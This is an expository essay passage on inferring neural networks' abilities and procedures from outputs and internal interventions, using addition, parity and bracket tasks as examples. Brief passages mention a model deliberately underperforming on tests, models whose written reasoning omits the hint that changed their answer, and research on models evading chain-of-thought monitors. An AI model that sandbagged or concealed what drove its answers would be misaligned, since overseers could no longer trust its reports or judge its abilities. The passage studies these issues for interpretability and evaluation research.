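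### The same answers from different procedures

Testing all 10 billion sums would cover the rare cases but still not identify the procedure. In school we add 555 and 448 from right to left, carrying as we go. Quirke and colleagues describe a method that works from left to right and treats a column that adds up to 9 as uncertain until the columns to its right have been checked for a carry. Here the hundreds and tens both add up to 9, so the answer could begin with 9 or 10. The units add up to 13, which settles both columns, and the answer is 1,003. The two methods give the same answer to every sum, so correct answers can't show which one a network uses.

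Perfect accuracy on a very large number of sums would at least show that a small network exploits regularities in addition, though not whether it uses a single procedure or many partial rules. Beckmann and Queloz argue that simple and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same language model, so the useful question is which one produces the answer to a given problem. A model might recall the answer to 25 + 25, but estimate the size of a longer sum and calculate its last digit, and a total score doesn't separate these mechanisms.

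Procedures that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on another. The two kinds of sorting network were equally accurate on lists of 16 numbers, but only one kind could sort much longer lists. A claim that a model "can sort" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which lists.

### Failures that conceal an ability

An answer may be marked wrong for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer. It recommends looking for a consistent pattern across a "capability slice", a group of items that share relevant conditions. For example, a slice might contain five-digit sums in which exactly two neighbouring columns add up to 9. If a model fails throughout that slice but succeeds on sums without such columns, accidental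 errors are no longer a good explanation for the failures.

The number of attempts also affects what outputs show about a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. It treats success as practically impossible below one threshold and reliable above a higher one. Many tasks fall between the two, so a model may fail every attempt in a short series but succeed at least once in a longer one.

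Tokenisation can obscure an ability by giving the network different representations of the same quantity. If a tokenizer splits 12345 into "123" and "45" but 6789 into "678" and "9", the first token represents hundreds in 12345 and tens in 6789. The network must then determine how many digits follow that token before it can align the columns. Quirke and colleagues gave every digit its own token, and they cite research attributing the arithmetic ability of LLaMA, Meta's language model, mainly to its consistent tokenisation of numbers.

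A task may also require several abilities, any of which can cause a failure. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a way to separate them in models that process both images and text. The tester measures performance on the same task under three conditions:

- **Natural capability:** the model receives no help with the prerequisites.
- **Intrinsic capability:** the tester supplies correct answers to the prerequisites.
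- **Resilience capability:** the tester supplies false answers to the prerequisites.

Suppose a model has to read two prices from a photograph and add them. If it gets 40% of the totals right unaided but 95% when the prompt also states the prices, its main difficulty is reading the photograph. If its accuracy falls to 5% when the prompt states false prices, it relies on the supplied numbers even when the photograph contradicts them. These comparisons test only the prerequisites the tester has identified, so an ability the tester overlooked could still be responsible for the remaining errors.

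No set of failures proves that an ability is absent, because a better test might always succeed. Evidence of absence can still build up as different remedies fail. Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to improve a one-layer network that had trouble with long carries. More hard examples made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Adding heads to the single layer did not help, nor did replacing "=" with "equals", which gave the network more positions for computation before its answer. Two layers with two heads each also failed, but two layers with three heads brought a large improvement. This pattern suggests that the network was too small for the task under their training conditions, rather than that the prompt failed to bring out an ability it already had.

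A model might also underperform deliberately, and its wrong answers could then look just like those of a model without the ability.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, having an ability, from performance, using it in a particular situation. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one language. An observer may have to create the right circumstances to find out that the person knows the other.

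Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), where he argued that people and machines may behave differently because of superficial constraints rather than a difference in underlying ability. In their work on anthropocentric bias, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against overlooking outside factors that prevent a competent model from performing well, and against denying that a model is competent merely because its method differs from the human one. For instance, a network that adds using angles on a circle is still adding, even though people do it by carrying digits.

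In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define a capability conditionally. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Applying this definition depends largely on what counts as trying, which for a language model has to correspond to some condition that a tester can create. A failure under one prompt is not decisive because that prompt may not have created the condition.

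A claim of "hidden competence" can excuse any failure, so it needs evidence besides the failed test. Park and colleagues looked for such evidence inside small diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, guided by a description. In one set of experiments, they trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then requested small blue circles, a combination missing from the training images.

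Early in training, the models tended to produce something closer to a class they had seen, such as small red circles. Later, their outputs shifted rather suddenly towards the requested combination. Park and colleagues report that, at about the time of this shift, they could already get the right images by altering the models' internal activity, although ordinary prompts did not yet work. They describe two phases of learning, in which the model first learns to change a property such as colour independently, and only later learns to connect this ability to the prompt.

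This is good evidence that prompting can underestimate what a network can produce, but it comes from image generators trained on simple shapes. Park and colleagues present the extension to generative models in general as a hypothesis. They also cite language models that did much better on BIG-Bench tasks when prompts encouraged them to write out their reasoning, and they take this as a sign that the models were already competent. That conclusion is less secure, because writing out steps can let a network do a task it could not do in one pass. The improvement therefore shows only that the models are competent when they write out steps.

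Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because it can teach an ability as well as bring one out. A model that learns to add after 50 examples probably learned much of what it needed in earlier training, whereas one that needs a million may have learned the whole procedure during fine-tuning. A useful control is to train a network with random weights on the same examples. If only the pretrained model learns to add, the difference comes from its earlier training. That training might still have supplied only useful parts, such as a good representation of digits, rather than a complete method of addition.

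### Whether written reasoning shows the procedure

Asking a model to explain its method does not reliably show how it computed an answer. When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which did not match the computation that researchers had traced. It wrote this explanation after giving the answer. A chain of thought is more promising evidence because it comes before the answer and can affect it, but it may not describe everything the network does.

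In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that writing tokens can help a transformer even when the tokens mean nothing. They trained small transformers on two artificial problems, one of which was to determine whether any three items in a list added up to zero in modular arithmetic. Networks that first produced a row of dots could solve problems that networks without the extra tokens could not. The dots gave the network more positions at which to compute, but a reader could not learn the method from them.

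The networks learned to use the dots only with specific, detailed supervision. The experiment therefore shows that hidden computation is possible, but not that ordinary language models rely on it. Dots also give the network more positions to process in parallel, but because they are all the same, they cannot carry an intermediate result back to the network's input. A model probably needs to write down something that depends on the objects' current order to track five objects through a long list of swaps.

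Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what determined its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it.

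A hint of this kind affects the answer without requiring any written work. Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that such cases should be distinguished from tasks too hard for the model to do without writing. When they made the tasks in earlier experiments harder, the models had to write down more of the relevant reasoning. This fits the theory of what transformers can compute in a single pass. Written reasoning should be more informative about a long calculation than about a preference or a quick guess.

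An experimenter can test whether a model relies on its written steps by changing one of them. For example, if a model tracking the order of five objects has written BECDA, the experimenter can change this to BEDCA and let the model continue. If the later orders follow from the altered one, the model is using the text as its record. If it still reaches the original answer, it must have kept or recovered the information in another way. Even in the first case, the text shows only the result of each step, not whether the network applies each swap with a table, a set of partial rules or a more general operation.

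### Tests that separate strategies

Behavioural tests can show more than a single score does. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should study AI agents by systematically varying their circumstances and observing their actions. They begin with the example of two negotiators who obtain the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An observer can tell the two strategies apart by watching the negotiators or by changing the situation.

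There are similar examples in robotics. In one study, controllers that could only switch motors fully on or off scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard simulated tasks, although such commands could damage a real robot. In another, a simple oscillator that ignored all sensors was competitive with learned controllers. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. The standard scores did not reflect either difference, but both could be found without examining the controllers' internal workings.

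Addition allows especially precise tests of this kind. Take 555 + 446, in which the units add up to 11 and the other columns to 9. Procedures that check different numbers of columns for a carry give different answers:

| Columns checked | Answer to 555 + 446 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 901 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,001 |

The wrong answers are more informative here than the right one, because each comes from a particular limitation.

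The error rate can also help identify a model's limitation. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer network that added five-digit numbers. It handled short carries such as 45 + 55 but had trouble with longer ones such as 445 + 555, as expected if it checked only two columns. Quirke and colleagues tested a later version of this network on a million sums, and it got 12,621 wrong, or 1.26%. The expected error rate on random sums is 1.35% for a procedure that checks two columns, 17.4% for one that checks one column, and 0.09% for one that checks three.

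Quirke and colleagues give 901 as the network's answer to 555 + 446, which is what the one-column procedure would produce. But the overall error rate rules out that procedure as a general description, so the example may be a simplification, or the network may treat some positions differently. Sorting the network's errors by the length of the carry would be a better test than a single example or the overall error rate.

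Patterns of errors need a suitable comparison. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examined models' errors on 20-digit sums, which were longer than those in training. Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row. If the test sums were random, this is little evidence that carries cause the errors, because almost any set of sums would show the same pattern. More than 99.9% of random 20-digit sums contain at least three carries, and about 99% contain two in a row. The positions of the errors are more informative. Most wrong answers had only a few wrong digits, concentrated in the first two places, so the models had not lost the procedure altogether.

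Testers can also design items so that different weaknesses produce different patterns of errors. Suppose that half of the sums in a test are long and, independently, half involve carries. A model that fails on all long sums and a model that fails on all sums with carries both score 50%, but their scores on the four combinations of length and carrying distinguish them. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) develops this idea into a statistical method that estimates several abilities at once from the demands of each item and the pattern of successes and failures. The paper shows that systems with similar overall scores can have very different levels of ability.

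All these methods compare explanations that someone has already proposed. The table for 555 + 446 can distinguish procedures that check one, two or three columns, but a model could also produce 1,001 by recalling a stored answer or using a different method of addition. More varied tests eliminate more alternatives, but they can't eliminate one that gives the correct answer to every item.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter which procedure a model uses. Someone who uses a model to add prices needs correct totals, whether the network carries digits or adds angles. A large test with prices like those in actual use is better evidence that the totals will be correct than a description of the network's circuit, which may leave out components that cause errors. The procedure becomes important when the inputs may change, when rare errors would have serious consequences, or when the question is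 how the network works.

### Claims that outputs can settle

A single output can show that a model is able to produce a result, provided that it is unlikely to have guessed or copied it. The chance of guessing a ten-digit product is about one in 9 billion, so one correct product of two new numbers is strong evidence that the model calculated it somehow, but weak evidence that it will calculate the next one correctly. Showing that requires repeated trials, which can put an upper bound on the error rate for inputs drawn in the same way and tested under the same conditions.

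Outputs can also refute a proposed procedure. If a model reliably gives 1,001 for 555 + 446, and gets similar sums right, it does not decide every carry by checking only two columns. If it repeatedly gives 901, it does not add correctly on those inputs, even if its written explanation describes correct addition. Such a refutation can be decisive because the proposed procedure implies specific outputs. The claim that a model "uses heuristics" cannot be tested this way until someone specifies which heuristics and how they combine.

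Showing that a model cannot do a task is harder than showing that it can, because the model might succeed with prompts, formats or amounts of computation that nobody has tried. Testers can establish the narrower claim that it fails reliably under stated conditions. When two procedures give the same answer to every input, outputs cannot show which one the model uses, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

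## What looking inside the model adds

Researchers collect evidence from inside a network mainly with probes, ablations and interchange interventions. Each method answers a different question, and each can mislead:

| Method | Question about the carry in an addition | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Is the carry present in this activity? | The probe may work out the carry itself from the two digits |
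| Ablation | Does the network need this component? | Another component may do the same job, so nothing changes |
| Interchange intervention | Does this activity hold the carry that the network uses? | The swap may move another value that changes along with the carry |

### Looking for the carry

Suppose that when a model processes 27 + 15, its residual stream holds the units digits, 7 and 5, as two separate numbers. A linear probe can identify every carry by adding the digits and checking whether the total exceeds 9.5, even if the network itself never adds them at that point. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) makes the general point that a probe shows that a property is present, but only an intervention can show that the network uses it.

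A probe can also miss a carry that the network computes. Quirke and colleagues found that probes separated carries less clearly in their networks for adding 10- to 13-digit numbers than in smaller ones, although the larger networks also added accurately and other tests suggested that they used the same algorithm.

No single component in their accurate networks was necessary for the carry, because several heads deliver it to the position that needs it. They therefore also ran the ablation test in reverse, keeping only the components they had identified as useful and replacing all the others with their average activity. In a network for five-digit addition, keeping 48 of 152 components preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping a random 48 preserved none. The figure fell to 62% when they used activity from other inputs instead of averages, so the result of an ablation also depends on what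 replaces the component.

The reverse test showed that the list was incomplete for a six-digit network that could also subtract. The listed components preserved only about half of the network's accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and 37% on those with negative answers. Heads that bring the borrowed 1 to the answer were missing from the list because removing any one of them had little effect. Restoring about ten components raised both figures to at least 94%.

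An ablation can mislead in the other direction if it damages more than the carry. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) tested for this by removing heads from the second layer of an addition network, then adjusting the answers by 1 to see whether the network had merely mishandled the carry. Without certain heads, the network sometimes added 1 to sums that had no carry, which suggests that these heads help determine where a carried 1 belongs. The accuracy score alone would not have revealed this. Similarly, removing the second attention layer showed which sorting models needed it but not what it computed.

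An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim. The researcher runs the network on a base sum and a source sum, then combines the two activity vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$:

$$h_{b\leftarrow s} = \pi h_s + (I-\pi)h_b.$$

Here $\pi$ picks out the part of the vector that supposedly holds the carry, and $I-\pi$ picks out the rest. The network then finishes the base sum with the source's carry. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. When Quirke and colleagues swapped just the deciding carry, only the digit that depended on it changed, while control swaps that left the carry the same had no such effect. These results are better evidence that their networks use the carry than the probes or the ablations.

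A swap can still mislead if the pairs of sums are badly chosen. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, an interchange test on two-digit addition seemed to locate the carry at the last token, in the middle layers. But in the pairs that made up the test, the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, so the swap had probably moved that digit instead. Take 27 + 15 = 42 as the base sum. The source sum determines whether the test can tell the two explanations apart:

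| Source sum | Its carry | Its tens digit | New answer if the swap moves the carry | New answer if it moves the tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 15 = 38 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 61 + 12 = 73 | 0 | 7 | 32 | 72 |

Muratore and Mathis point out another limit, which is that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the answer the algorithm predicts after a swap, not on the steps that lead to it. Their method therefore doesn't require a full algorithm. For the carry, the researcher states the two possible answers, with and without it, and which one the swap should produce. On the *MIB* tests, this worked about as well as training on pairs whose answers came from a complete algorithm. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence about the swapped value than about the rest of the procedure.

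### Thirty accurate networks with different circuits

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used interchange interventions to count the units that carry an answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six-bit strings and report at each position whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

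To find the units that store this information, the researchers ran a network on two three-bit beginnings. They copied the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then let the network read three more bits. Suppose the beginnings are 100 and 110 and the continuation is 010. If the copied units carry the count, the network should answer "odd", because 110 and 010 together contain three ones. Otherwise it should answer "even", because 100 and 010 together contain two. There are only 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, so the researchers could calculate the exact success rate for every set of units.

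Circuit size here means the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three, and one had four.

They found similar differences in language models. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". They copied in the output of chosen attention heads from a version of the sentence that repeated Mary's name instead, and checked whether the model then preferred "John". At a 90% threshold, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, needed three heads. Five models with the same design, which differed from one another only in their random seed, each needed two. At a 95% threshold, some of these five needed three heads and others still needed two. All six models had accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8%.

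These counts depend on the threshold. At 95%, a pair of heads that succeeds 94.9% of the time is not enough, so a tiny difference in performance can change the count. In one of the five models, the count at this threshold changed from two to three and back in the second half of training, while accuracy hardly moved. A different number of heads also does not imply a different algorithm. The accurate addition networks of Quirke and colleagues all performed the same sub-tasks, such as working out each column's carry, but they assigned these to different heads and duplicated them to different degrees. The experiments of He and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that equally accurate networks can have different circuits, but not that the networks they studied follow different procedures.

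### The number of interventions a claim requires

He and colleagues also calculated how much data a claim about a network's mechanism requires. They call a testing rule a certificate if it has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting the claim when the claim is false. The cost depends on a quantity $D^*$, which measures how well one intervention, on average, distinguishes the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim is false:

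$$D^* = \max_{w}\;\inf_{\theta'}\;\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over mechanisms that would make the claim false, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that the experimenter spends on intervention $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the probabilities of the outcomes differ between the two mechanisms. He and colleagues proved that a certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim needs, on average, at least

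$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. For a claim that some set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, $D^*$ depends on the true success rate $\mu$ of the best set:

$$D^* = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{0.9}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{0.1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound gives these figures:

| True success rate | $D^*$ | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0513 | 58 |
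| 95% | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,230 |

Halving the distance to the threshold, from two percentage points to one, roughly quadruples the number of interventions required. In practice, certifying such claims took 3.5 to 19 times as many interventions as the bound.

If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues give an example with two small systems, one with feedback between its units and one without, that produce the same outputs from the same inputs at a particular delay. An experimenter who sees only the inputs and outputs at that delay can't tell which system is which, even after a billion trials. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. The example makes the limit on behavioural evidence precise, and the same limit applies to internal experiments that don't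 record the relevant units.

Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its success rate on a batch of prompts and checking whether that rate exceeds the threshold. With hundreds of candidate sets, one is likely to exceed the threshold by luck. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, testing every candidate set on the same 100 prompts still confirmed it 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the test confirmed such claims 16% of the time.

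The researchers then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on the task with the two names, on recalling capital cities and on answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim that at most a certain number of heads was enough and predicted how many interventions they would need to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range 89% of the time.

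Showing that no smaller set of heads would do takes more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Where the researchers could certify both that a set was sufficient and that no smaller one was, they knew the size of the circuit. Recalling a capital took exactly two heads in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, but three in the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion.

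The 220 claims concern particular circuits, not whole algorithms. A certified set of heads moves the answer to the last position of a prompt in a given format. The certificate doesn't show how the model found the repeated name or where it stored the capital. None of the tasks involved arithmetic.

### Many explanations for one network

Even with complete access to a network, several explanations of how it works may remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

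The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, or ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that were consistent with their activity. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

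As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These numbers overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two parts of the network as two explanations. XOR is also unusually easy to explain in several ways, since it has only four possible inputs. When a network had to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A task like ten-digit addition may narrow the possibilities much further. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may differ from their small networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to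 disappear in larger models should show why.

If two explanations both correctly predict what happens when an engineer changes the network, either is good enough for making the change, but claiming to have found *the* algorithm requires more evidence. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single one out. They suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

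### Attention patterns that reveal nothing

Looking at one part of a network at a time creates further problems. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The textbook method keeps a list of open brackets and closes the most recent one first. A transformer could imitate this by attending to the last bracket that is still open, and earlier researchers had reported such attention patterns.

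A transformer can also solve the task while attending equally to every token. Suppose its first layer computes the type and depth of each bracket, and each closing bracket contributes a vector that cancels the one from its matching opening bracket. After "[()", the round brackets cancel and only the contribution of "[" remains, so "]" is the only closing bracket allowed. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate valid strings of any length. Trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate, even though their attention patterns contain no information about the brackets.

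Ordinary training did not tend to produce the readable pattern either. Networks trained this way were at least 97% accurate, but across 40 random starts, their attention patterns on one test string differed from each other by about 2.2 on the researchers' measure, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can share any one chosen weight matrix and still do different things.

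Their argument applies to methods that interpret a head or a matrix by itself, not to those that trace a whole circuit. But tracing a whole circuit can also mislead researchers if they describe its activity in the wrong terms, as they did with modular multiplication before Nguyen reordered the numbers.

### Testing the methods on known algorithms

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose algorithm they already know, such as one built with *Tracr*, which compiles programs into transformer weights. For example, they could compile the RASP sorting program and check whether the method finds where the network stores each number's place in the sorted list. Failure would reveal a fault in the method, but success would be less conclusive because compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones and can express only some of what trained ones do. *Tracr* also proposes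 replacing parts of a trained model with compiled parts. The model should keep working if the explanation of the replaced parts is right.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the task. Then they check whether the first network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the second network, and repeat the comparison from the second network's side. If a network is closer to its own variant $s$ times in $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score is

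$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

To calibrate the test, they wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The score can therefore distinguish broad similarity from an exact match, at least for programs like these.

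Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with up to about 2.8 billion weights, on the task with the two names. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. If the score is reliable, researchers could study this task in a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Two of the smaller Pythia models unexpectedly resembled GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. Their test also relies on earlier circuit research, because they had to know which components they could change without affecting the task.

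One of those earlier studies, by Tigges and colleagues, found that larger Pythia models use more components for the same procedure. He and colleagues' two- and three-head circuits could likewise implement the same procedure as each other, and a test like Sun and Toneva's might show whether they do.

### How far the methods reach in large models

Interchange interventions work on arithmetic in larger models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes such experiments on Llama 3 8B and other language models. The researchers identified MLP neurons that seemed to handle one digit of the answer, such as the hundreds, and replaced their activity with activity from another sum. For example, if the original answer is 347 and the other sum's answer is 892, replacing the activity of the hundreds neurons should make 847 more likely. The swaps did make such answers more likely, with little effect on the other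 digits. This is good evidence that these neurons influence a particular digit, but it doesn't show how they calculate it.

So far, researchers have explained whole procedures mainly in small networks. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that the algorithm in their networks carries over to large language models. Researchers have traced a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but found no satisfying explanation for most prompts. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

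Part of the difficulty is that every intervention requires access to the network's internal activity, so outside researchers mostly work with open models. The largest model that He and colleagues audited has 7.6 billion weights and dates from 2024. The number of possible sets of heads, up to $10^{26}$ in their audits, adds to the difficulty. A search can propose a few promising sets, and an experimenter can certify that one of them is enough. Checking every alternative is feasible for single heads and pairs, but large circuits have too many possible sets to check.
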